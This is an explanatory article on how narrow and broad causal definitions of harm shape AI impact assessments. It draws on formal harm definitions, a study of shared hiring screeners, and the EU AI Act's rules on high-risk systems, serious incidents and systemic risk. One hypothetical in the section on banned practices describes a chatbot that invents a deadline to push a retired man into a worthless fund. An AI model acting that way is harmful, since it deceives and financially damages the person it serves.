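# Narrow and broad causal definitions of harm in AI impact assessments

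## What it means to say that an AI system caused a harm

An impact assessment is a structured examination, usually done before a system is used, of how it may affect people, institutions or the environment. The idea comes from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write such assessments before approving roads, dams and pipelines. Governments and companies now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Assessors must decide early which bad outcomes to attribute to the system under review and which to attribute to other causes, such as the people who used it, other systems, or an economy that was changing anyway.

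Under a narrow definition, a harm counts only if someone can trace it to a particular AI system or model through an identifiable causal path. A broad definition also includes harms to which AI contributes along with many other causes, and harms that appear only in aggregate, such as a shift in a labour market or in public debate. The choice matters because usually no one is required to look for harms that fall outside the definition.

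### Harm, hazard, risk and impact

Philosophical discussions of harm usually start with the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who in *Harm to Others* (1984) treated harm as a setback to someone's interests. An interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as health, property, reputation or livelihood. For criminal law, Feinberg added that the setback must be wrongful. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop, for example, has suffered a setback but has not been wronged. A setback leaves a person worse off than in some other condition they would or should have been in, and many of the difficulties discussed below come from disagreement about which condition that is.

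Engineers use a related vocabulary. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property and the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard, which they call a "risk source", is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and it comes before the harm in the causal chain. If a vendor trains a hiring model on an unrepresentative group of employees, the flawed model is the hazard, and the harm is the loss to the applicants it wrongly rejects. "Impact" is the broadest of these terms and covers any effect, good or bad.

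People often confuse harms with hazards. AIAAIC, which keeps a public register of AI incidents, reviewed several published taxonomies and, in a piece carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, pointed to one from Microsoft that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe is a hazard, and it may never hurt anyone. If hazards count as harms, a causal test cannot be applied to them, because nobody has lost anything yet.

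### Five tests of causation

Courts and philosophers have several ways of linking a harm to a cause. AI policy borrows from all of them, often without saying which.

Under the but-for test, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. If a bank's scoring model declines a loan that the loan officer would otherwise have approved, the model is a cause of the refusal. The test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) borrow a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Batman would have died even without the heart attack, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the heart attack did not cause his death.

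Material contribution is a looser test, under which a cause counts if it added substantially to the harm, even alongside other causes. The standard British case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal in which silica dust from two sources had damaged a foundry worker's lungs. The employer was at fault for only one source, but the House of Lords still held it liable.

Foreseeability is a limit on responsibility that lawyers apply after they have found a cause. The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person could have anticipated. In 1961 the Privy Council ruled on a case in which furnace oil from a ship in Sydney harbour caught fire and burned a wharf. It held that those in charge of the ship did not have to pay for the fire damage because they could not reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water.

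Another person's free and informed decision, coming between an act and a harm, may break the causal chain. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor looks at the same scan and signs it off, it is debatable whether the system is still the cause. The harm in this example is indirect, because it passes through a later decision or event. Direct harm follows from an AI output or action with no later human decision in between. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) discusses systems where clinicians make the final decision, and adds that causes can lie anywhere along the supply chain, from data collection to the way people use the finished product.

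Counterfactual uplift, a newer concept, is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that any library also holds, the uplift is close to zero. This is a version of the but-for test that measures how much difference the model makes and specifies what it is compared with.

Most of these tests come from court cases, where the victim is known and the events have already happened. Liability rules, which determine who pays, still work that way, but an impact assessment has to anticipate harm. Habli calls the two tasks backward-looking and forward-looking causation, and warns that the opacity of AI systems makes both difficult.

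### The hiring example

Suppose that many employers screen applicants with the same model, bought from one vendor, and that a well-qualified woman is applying for entry-level jobs. Things can go wrong at four levels:

- (A) The model rejects her outright, and no person at the company sees her application.
- (B) A recruiter rejects her because of her low score.
- (C) Every employer using the model rejects her.
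- (D) Entry-level hiring changes across the whole market: who gets a first job, how many such jobs there are, what people do to get past the screen.

Level A is direct harm and level B is indirect harm. Level D is diffuse harm, which is spread over many people or institutions and produced by many uses together, so nobody can show that any single use caused it. Level C doesn't fit any of these labels well, so it deserves the most attention.

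*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides good data on the first three levels. It uses records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played a set of online games, and a model built for the position turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". About 42% of applications received "do not recommend".

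Formally, this is level B, since the employer makes the decision. But the average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for recruiters to read, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. They could not observe what hiring managers did next, so this is a reasonable inference. It suggests that levels A and B are less distinct than they appear. A rule that excuses the vendor whenever a human makes the final decision would excuse it even when the human had no time to disagree.

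For level C, suppose ten employers each use their own screener, and each screener wrongly rejects the applicant with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If the ten employers share one model with the same error rate, the chance is 0.2, or one in five.

Suppose ten employers replace their separate screeners with one shared model. Each still wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find the same error rate at each. If 1,000 equally qualified people apply to all ten, both arrangements produce about 2,000 wrongful rejections. With separate screeners, each person receives around two, whereas with the shared model, about 200 people are rejected by every employer and the other 800 by none.

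The real market lies between these extremes. Of the people in the pymetrics data who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying more widely, to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. As a check, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies with no single vendor in common. The outcomes in that experiment matched the pattern expected from independent decisions almost exactly.

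Shared models explain little of this correlation. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. Most of the correlation seems to come from different models reading the same stored game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say which rejections were mistakes, which is a given in the ten-screener calculation. When they ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. The lockout therefore covered the places where people had applied, but not all of the vendor's clients.

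Under the but-for test, who caused the harm at level C depends on how the harm is defined. If the harm is being rejected by all ten employers, each employer counts as a cause, because a single acceptance would have prevented it. But the applicant has lost work, and passing the screen only gets her application read by a recruiter. Suppose one in ten applications that a recruiter reads leads to an offer. If only employer seven had let her through, she would still have had a 90% chance of getting no offer, so its rejection alone probably did not deprive her of a job. The same is true of each of the other nine employers, and a court that requires causation on the balance of probabilities would find that none of them caused the loss. Yet if all ten had let her through, her chance of at least one offer would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the ten rejections together probably did deprive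 her of a job.

The same test gives a different result when applied to the vendor's model. If that model had scored her correctly, none of the ten rejections would have happened. Level C can therefore be traced to a particular model, though not to any particular employer. A narrow definition would cover it if written around the model, but not if written around each employer's use.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the alarm about shared models is overdone. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the employers rank them. The comparison with independent screeners holds every employer's pass mark fixed, so more people pass somewhere, which amounts to imagining extra jobs. They argue that a shared model changes who is left out but not how many. They also doubt that reaching a recruiter is worth much to someone who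 doesn't get the job, and they point out that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in ninety.

Their argument about the total is right in theory, and the ten-screener calculation does assume fixed pass marks. But it is a much weaker answer to the applicant herself, who is qualified and has been rejected ten times because of one error. It is little comfort to her that somebody else passed. Level C can be a serious harm to particular people and no loss to the market as a whole, in which case an assessor who looks only at the unemployment rate will not find it.

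### A formal definition and what the default determines

Beckers and colleagues set out to define harm precisely enough for a machine to apply the definition. They start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. An analyst can set one variable and recompute the rest. Their account of causation is contrastive, so a causal claim always has the form "X = x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′." The claim is true if it meets three conditions. First, X = x and o both happened. Second, switching X to x′ produces o′, though the analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values. Third, X contains no unnecessary variables.

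The definition handles the Batman case correctly because it lets the analyst hold some facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, who was already dead. If the analyst holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack was the cause. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, the definition reduces to the ordinary but-for test.

Harm then needs two more ingredients, a utility u for each outcome and a default utility d. The event X = x harms a person if

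- u(o) < d, so that she ends up below the default; and
- X = x rather than some x′ caused o rather than some o′ with u(o′) > u(o), so that she could have had something better.

The default is meant to distinguish harming from failing to help. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to call this harm, because he had no reason to expect them. It would sound less odd if Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season. Similarly, a waiter left without a tip has grounds for complaint in the United States but perhaps not in much of Europe, although the causal structure is identical.

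At level A, the causal condition is easily met. If the model had passed the applicant, a recruiter would have read her application, which would have been better for her. Whether the rejection harmed her depends on the default. If qualified people who answer an advertisement can expect to have their applications read, the rejection left her worse off than the default and so harmed her. If employers owe applicants nothing, the model only failed to benefit her, as in the golf clubs example.

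Because the definition is deterministic, applying it to Level C requires replacing the one-in-ten chance with a rule that she gets an offer once three recruiters have read her application. If one employer's verdict is reversed, she still has no offer, whatever else is held at its actual value, so no single rejection is a cause. Reversing any three rejections gets her an offer, so every set of three is a cause, and each of the ten employers is, in the terms of the definition, "part of a cause". The but-for test has no such category. The shared model's score is a cause by itself, since reversing it reverses all ten verdicts.

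A causal link does not by itself establish harm, which also depends on the default used for comparison. If the default is having a job offer, the shared score harmed her, and so did each set of three rejections. If the default is the ordinary condition of a job seeker, who has no offer until someone makes one, nothing harmed her. The first default has a problem, as Hedden and Raghavan's arithmetic shows. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people fall below it whatever the employers do. Beckers and colleagues do not say how to choose a default. They regard this flexibility as a merit because people who disagree can at least see what they disagree about, though a regulator who has to decide a case may find it less helpful.

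In the companion paper *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define the size of a harm as the gap between the person's actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. They show that adding up these gaps over a population can mislead. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 each suffer one unit of harm, the sum doesn't show whether all 1,000 are poor and from one ethnic group, which would make the harm look very different. They propose a penalty that applies when the average harm to any group listed in advance exceeds the general average by a set margin.

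The hiring example raises a problem for the phrase "listed in advance". There are 2,000 rejections under both arrangements, and the 200 people whom the shared model shuts out may have nothing in common except their scores. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about US agencies, whose powers cover discrimination by race, sex or age, although repeated rejections don't always follow those lines.

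### Four ways of being narrow

A definition can be narrow in the causal link it requires, the interests it protects, the size and timing of the harm it counts, or the baseline it uses for comparison. These four vary independently, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The strictest rule for the causal link covers only level A. Accepting harms that pass through a human decision adds level B, and accepting material contribution adds the employers at level C. At level D, nobody can trace a causal path, so the evidence has to be statistical. One example is the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure.

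A definition can also be broad about causes but narrow about which interests count. If only death, injury and property damage count, the hiring example is not a harm at any of the four levels, even A, where the causal path is very short. A size threshold has a similar effect, since one lost job is too small to meet a minimum of mass casualties or very large financial losses. The change at level D might involve enough money, but it happens over years, so a definition limited to sudden events would exclude it.

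The baseline is the least visible of the four and probably the easiest to manipulate. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. Richens, Beard and Thompson's rival definition takes "no treatment" as the default and uses but-for causation. It implies that the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options with one another and take a cure as the default, so they find that the treatments harm 16% and 20%, although the patients and death rates are the same.

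Pooling data across positions is another way to choose a baseline. In the pooled pymetrics data, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants passed the screen, a ratio of about 0.9. US regulators generally start to worry below 0.8, so this result would not usually concern them. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination call for, and found a statistically significant shortfall below that line for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Pooling hid this harm, the reverse of level C.

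### How far "safety" should stretch

The current debate is mostly about which interests count. System safety, the engineering discipline used for nuclear plants and aircraft, has traditionally meant keeping the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment at an acceptable level. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What* that this worked because older systems followed fixed rules in closed settings and could do little other damage. A chatbot can do other kinds of damage. They cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which text-based AI tools promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject.

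They would therefore add psychological harm, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This includes minor distress, but a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, and a risk of brief irritation is presumably acceptable. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological". Existing tools can also cover psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, a standard device that shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and safeguards in between. In their diagram, the unwanted event is abusive chatbot output.

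Others want a broader definition. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has listed effects on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Fearnley and colleagues reject this broader scope because systemic harms are slow and indirect, they depend on politics and culture as much as on any product, and engineers have no workable method for identifying or rating them in advance. They also worry about overload, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency taking on discrimination and layoffs as well.

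In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) call the loss of precision "concept creep", a term from psychology for the way words about harm come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. They see benefits in this, since assessors consider more of what a system does and developers have to specify which harms they mean. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept of safety risks becoming "operationally meaningless". They add that keeping to the traditional definition may leave real damage unaddressed, and they do not favour either approach.

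The objection from method is a good reason not to ask safety engineers to certify that a product will not erode democracy. It is weaker against impact assessments, which can draw on economists and statisticians as well as engineers. Fearnley and colleagues leave social and economic harms to "ethical AI", which is sensible only if somebody is actually doing that work. Some systemic harms can also be measured. Bommasani and colleagues quantified level C, and to do so they needed access to the vendor's records more than a new method. The vendor, pymetrics, agreed to give them access, but they expect that publishing the results may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

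## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use the systems in their own work. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. The page's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. The remaining systems are subject to almost no obligations.

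The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, by the probability and severity of harm (Article 3(2), in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Engineers usually multiply the two, so that a 1% chance of losing €10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of €100. The Act doesn't require this, and an assessor may give a rare disaster more weight than multiplying would. The Act's list of about 70 definitions doesn't include harm. Each article describes the harms it covers in its own words, and the causal link required also differs between articles.

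Legislators mostly assigned systems to risk levels in advance, according to their purpose, so the formula plays little part in deciding a system's level. A screener that one small firm uses and one that 150 employers share are both high-risk and carry the same duties.

### Manipulation and the other banned practices

Most of Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has the most elaborate causal chain in the Act. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

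Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to push a retired man into moving his savings to a worthless fund. He loses a lot, and the case passes the but-for test because he would otherwise have left his money where it was. The harm is indirect, but his decision does not break the causal chain because the deception kept it from being informed.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that the harm may accumulate over time, so slow damage to one person is included. Damage spread thinly over many people is harder to include. If a system changes the votes of 2% of a million users, an experiment might show that about 20,000 people voted differently without showing which ones. It is also unclear whether changing the result of an election is significant harm to a "group of persons".

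Several of the other bans don't require proof of harm. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions breaks the law even if nobody suffers, unless it does so for medical or safety reasons. The ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks it by designing a system for that purpose, or by selling one without adequate safeguards when such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose, so a foreseeable result is not enough.

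### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies to products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including border control and elections. Recruitment is on the list, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

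In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the first route because, according to its preamble, the old definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than their dangers justified. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a program that cuts a lift's energy use is covered only if a fault could injure passengers.

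Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The condition resembles the material contribution test, applied in advance to a whole type of system. The article lists four kinds of eligible task, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a single format would presumably qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

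A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. The screener in the hiring example does this, so it is high-risk even if its vendor argues that it only does preparatory work for a recruiter.

### What providers and deployers have to assess

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. After release, it must add any risks that monitoring data reveals. It must reduce all of these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

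Article 9(3) limits this process to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. This limit differs from a definition of harm that is narrow about causes, interests, size or baseline, because it depends on who can fix the problem. It has a sensible basis, since a vendor can correct a model that undervalues part-time work but can't do much about a shortage of entry-level jobs. The drawback is that when many providers each contribute a little to a foreseeable harm and none of them can fix it alone, none of them has to assess it.

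Two of the Act's provisions extend beyond a single system. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions "where relevant" when they monitor a system after release.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if those harms occur. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

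The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt. For example, a city council that uses a model to screen applicants for clerical jobs must write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that hires far more people with the same model does not have to. The chain may still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

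Even when Article 27 applies, each deployer examines only its own use. If the ten employers in the earlier calculation were all city councils, each would write its own assessment and report that the model wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. The 200 people whom all ten councils reject would not appear in any of the assessments. A deployer may reuse an assessment the provider has already done, but Article 27 doesn't require the provider to compare customers either.

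### Serious incidents

Articles 9 and 27 concern harm that might happen. Article 73 concerns harm that has happened, and requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
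- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty applies if a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, even if it hasn't been proven.

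The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of this definition, many of whose terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission tried to clarify them in September 2025 with its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. Under the draft, an incident is a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred. This is the but-for test with the added phrase "in its concrete form", which solves the Batman case. Death by cannonball is a different concrete event from death by heart attack, so the heart attack was the cause under the Commission's wording.

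The drawback of the addition is that almost anything that alters the details of a harm becomes a cause of it. Suppose a scheduling system wrongly moves an operation from morning to afternoon, and the patient dies of a complication that would have killed her at any hour. Her death in its concrete form, on that afternoon, depended on the scheduling error, so a provider that took the wording literally would have to report the death.

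The draft gives four examples of indirect harm:

- A system misreads a medical image, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

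The recruitment example matches level A of the hiring example, where no person sees the application. The Commission nevertheless treats the harm as indirect, presumably because the employer's policy turns the system's output into a rejection. The duty to report applies whether the harm is direct or indirect.

These examples show that a human decision does not break the causal chain. They are a less reliable guide to what providers must report, because only the recruitment example clearly falls under Article 73. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and Article 73(10) limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so the two medical examples would usually be handled under medical device law instead. A single refused loan would count only as part of a larger breach of rights, since it is not a death, an infrastructure failure or damage to property.

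The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the people operating the system. Providers remain responsible for the system's intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a recruiter uses a score meant for warehouse jobs to assess candidates for management, the provider's duty to report depends on whether it could have foreseen this. People often trust automated scores too readily, and providers should expect this, so the exclusion should cover few cases. But the provider is the first to judge which errors were unexpected, and it has an interest in classifying them that way.

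The draft also limits the interests that count. It counts psychological disease as harm to health only if it is serious enough to interfere with daily life, which leaves out the milder distress that Fearnley and colleagues would include in safety. It is stricter still about fundamental rights. Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" for the other three results but not for breaches of rights. The European Commission applies it to them anyway because Article 73 is about serious incidents, and would require a report only when a breach significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasonably wants to spare authorities large numbers of reports that need no action, but the draft gives no number for "large scale". If a screener rejects all six women who apply to a bakery, the vendor might not have to report it, even though the bakery has probably broken equality law.

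The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident more broadly than the EU does, in a definition the draft quotes in a footnote. It covers a "series of events" as well as a single one, and harm from "one or more AI systems", including harm from a system's development or ordinary use, harm to communities, and breaches of labour rights. The Act refers to a single system, and the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Harm that several systems cause together while working as designed can therefore be an incident under the OECD's definition but probably not under the EU's. However, the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents, which includes a rights violation only if the violation is itself serious, and this gives the Commission's reading some support.

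Article 73 also mentions widespread infringements, but under the draft a provider has to report one only if it is also a serious incident. Widespread infringements are breaches of EU law that harm the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states. The draft's examples of such interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Because only serious incidents have to be reported, the category shortens the deadline to two days but adds no duty to report diffuse harm. This reading fits the wording of Article 73, which sets the two-day limit for a report that is due only for serious incidents. If a system damaged democratic debate in five countries, its provider would have nothing to report unless the system had also caused one of the four listed results.

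### Unfinished guidance and postponed rules

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came almost two months late, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to its *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. After the July amendment, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the document as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. No final version seems to have appeared since, so the large-scale threshold and the exclusion of user error may yet change.

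The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include Articles 6, 9 and 27. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national arrangements for supervising and checking systems were late.

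Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. *Article 73*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives the two later dates. The amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in effect. In practice, Latvijas Banka's dates are probably right, and a vendor whose screener discriminates today has no duty under the Act to report it.

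### Harm to society

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha criticised the EU's approach while the Act was still a proposal. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), she starts from an account of harm close to Feinberg's and distinguishes three kinds. Individual harm sets back one person's interests. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, such as the people a biased face recognition system misidentifies. Societal harm sets back an interest everybody shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and adding up individual losses does not capture it. For example, if a manipulative system helps to elect a government, even voters the system never reached have to live under that government.

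Smuha argues that the law protects people mainly by letting individuals challenge what was done to them, which leaves no obvious person to challenge societal harm. Using environmental law as her model, she proposes mandatory impact assessments with public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to justice that do not depend on showing individual harm. She thought the Commission's 2021 proposal still focused too much on the individual.

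The enacted text partly answers her criticism. Article 1 includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection in what the Act is meant to protect, and Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to an authority, even if they have not suffered harm. The Act's category of systemic risk includes effects on "society as a whole", but it applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models.

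Most of the criticism still holds for high-risk systems. Article 1 treats democracy as one of the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, and the working provisions don't mention it separately. Articles 6, 7 and 9 refer only to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 27 requires deployers to consider categories of people and groups, but doesn't provide for public comment.

Article 7 lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III. The criteria for harm include how many people it could affect and whether it falls disproportionately on a particular group. The criterion for benefits includes those to "society at large". In a review of hiring tools, the Commission could therefore count faster economic growth in their favour, but no criterion for harm clearly covers damage to the whole labour market.

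In its draft, the European Commission interprets the phrase about fundamental rights in Article 3(49) "narrowly". This is evidence against a broader reading, though a defender of the Act could argue that fundamental rights are a broad category and that a court might read the right to vote as including the conditions that make a vote meaningful.

### The hiring example under the Act

From December 2027, the vendor's screener will be a high-risk system regardless of what happens to the applicant. Whether anyone has to look for the harm or report it depends on the level.

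Suppose that, at level A, the model rejects her because it is inaccurate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the vendor should have estimated the error rate in advance. But her rejection is probably not a serious incident, because an ordinary misjudgement breaches no obligation that protects fundamental rights. Rejecting her because she is a woman would breach such an obligation. The harm is then the unlawful treatment itself, so nobody has to show that she would have got the job. Discrimination law also already sets the default for comparison. The vendor must report the problem if it affects enough women.

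Level B adds a recruiter who follows the low score. This changes little, because the word "indirectly" covers such cases. The vendor could avoid that conclusion only by arguing that the recruiter's reliance on the score was an unexpected error, which would be hard to defend when a typical position attracts thousands of applications.

At level C, where every employer rejects her, the reason for the rejections matters more than their number. A shared model that marks down women at many companies discriminates on a large scale, so its vendor could not rely on the threshold that might excuse the bakery's vendor. If the model discriminates this way in three or more member states at once, the vendor probably has only two days to report it. But if the model makes an arbitrary mistake about 200 people who share no protected trait, the vendor probably has nothing to report, even though each of them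 has lost access to ten employers.

Article 9 might still cover the arbitrary mistake, and Article 9(3) does not exclude it, because the vendor can reduce the risk. Most of the correlation in the pymetrics data seems to have come from stored game results, and a vendor could let applicants replay the games sooner. It is less certain that a lockout is a risk to a fundamental right, but an assessor could argue that it is, because the Charter protects the right to engage in work. However, if the vendor treats each employer's model as a separate system with its own risk file, every file may look acceptable. Only the duty to analyse interactions between AI systems would lead the vendor to compare the models, and the vendor could decide that two models which never exchange data do not interact.

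Level D, the change across the whole market, falls outside nearly all of these provisions. If there are fewer first jobs, or applicants learn to game the screen, no system has deviated from its planned performance, and no single vendor or employer meets the but-for test. Article 9(3) excludes the change because no vendor could prevent it by redesigning its own product, and most private employers write no assessments under Article 27. The Commission must review Annex III regularly and could consider labour-market evidence when it does, but the usual remedy is to add a use to the list, which already includes recruitment.

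## Systemic risk in the EU's code for general-purpose models

The vendor in the hiring example might have rented a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, and instructed it to rank applicants. Its competitors could have rented the same model. The AI Act's separate rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" (Article 55).

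The Act presumes that a model belongs to this top group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, count nearly 1,000 participants in the process. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

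### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence with four conditions. The risk must:

- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models
- have a significant impact on the EU market
- have that impact because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
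- be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them

Most of the difficulty comes from the condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a risk meets this condition only if less advanced models do not pose it. This is a demanding but-for test, because it compares the outcome with a world that still has those less advanced models. Under this test, a model creates a systemic risk if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen and earlier models could not. Ranking men's CVs above women's would not count if earlier models did the same, however many employers use the new model.

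On a looser reading, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities if they make it worse or more widespread. Recital 110 of the Act supports this reading, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach, and its examples include disinformation and harmful bias. A recital cannot override an article, but anyone who prefers the strict reading has to explain why the recital includes those examples.

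The market condition is odd for a law that also protects democracy, since a distorted election has no obvious effect on a market. It is probably there because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The third condition is much broader. It lists a very wide range of interests, and the word "or" allows reach alone to make an impact significant, though the capability condition still applies. Any popular model meets the condition about spreading.

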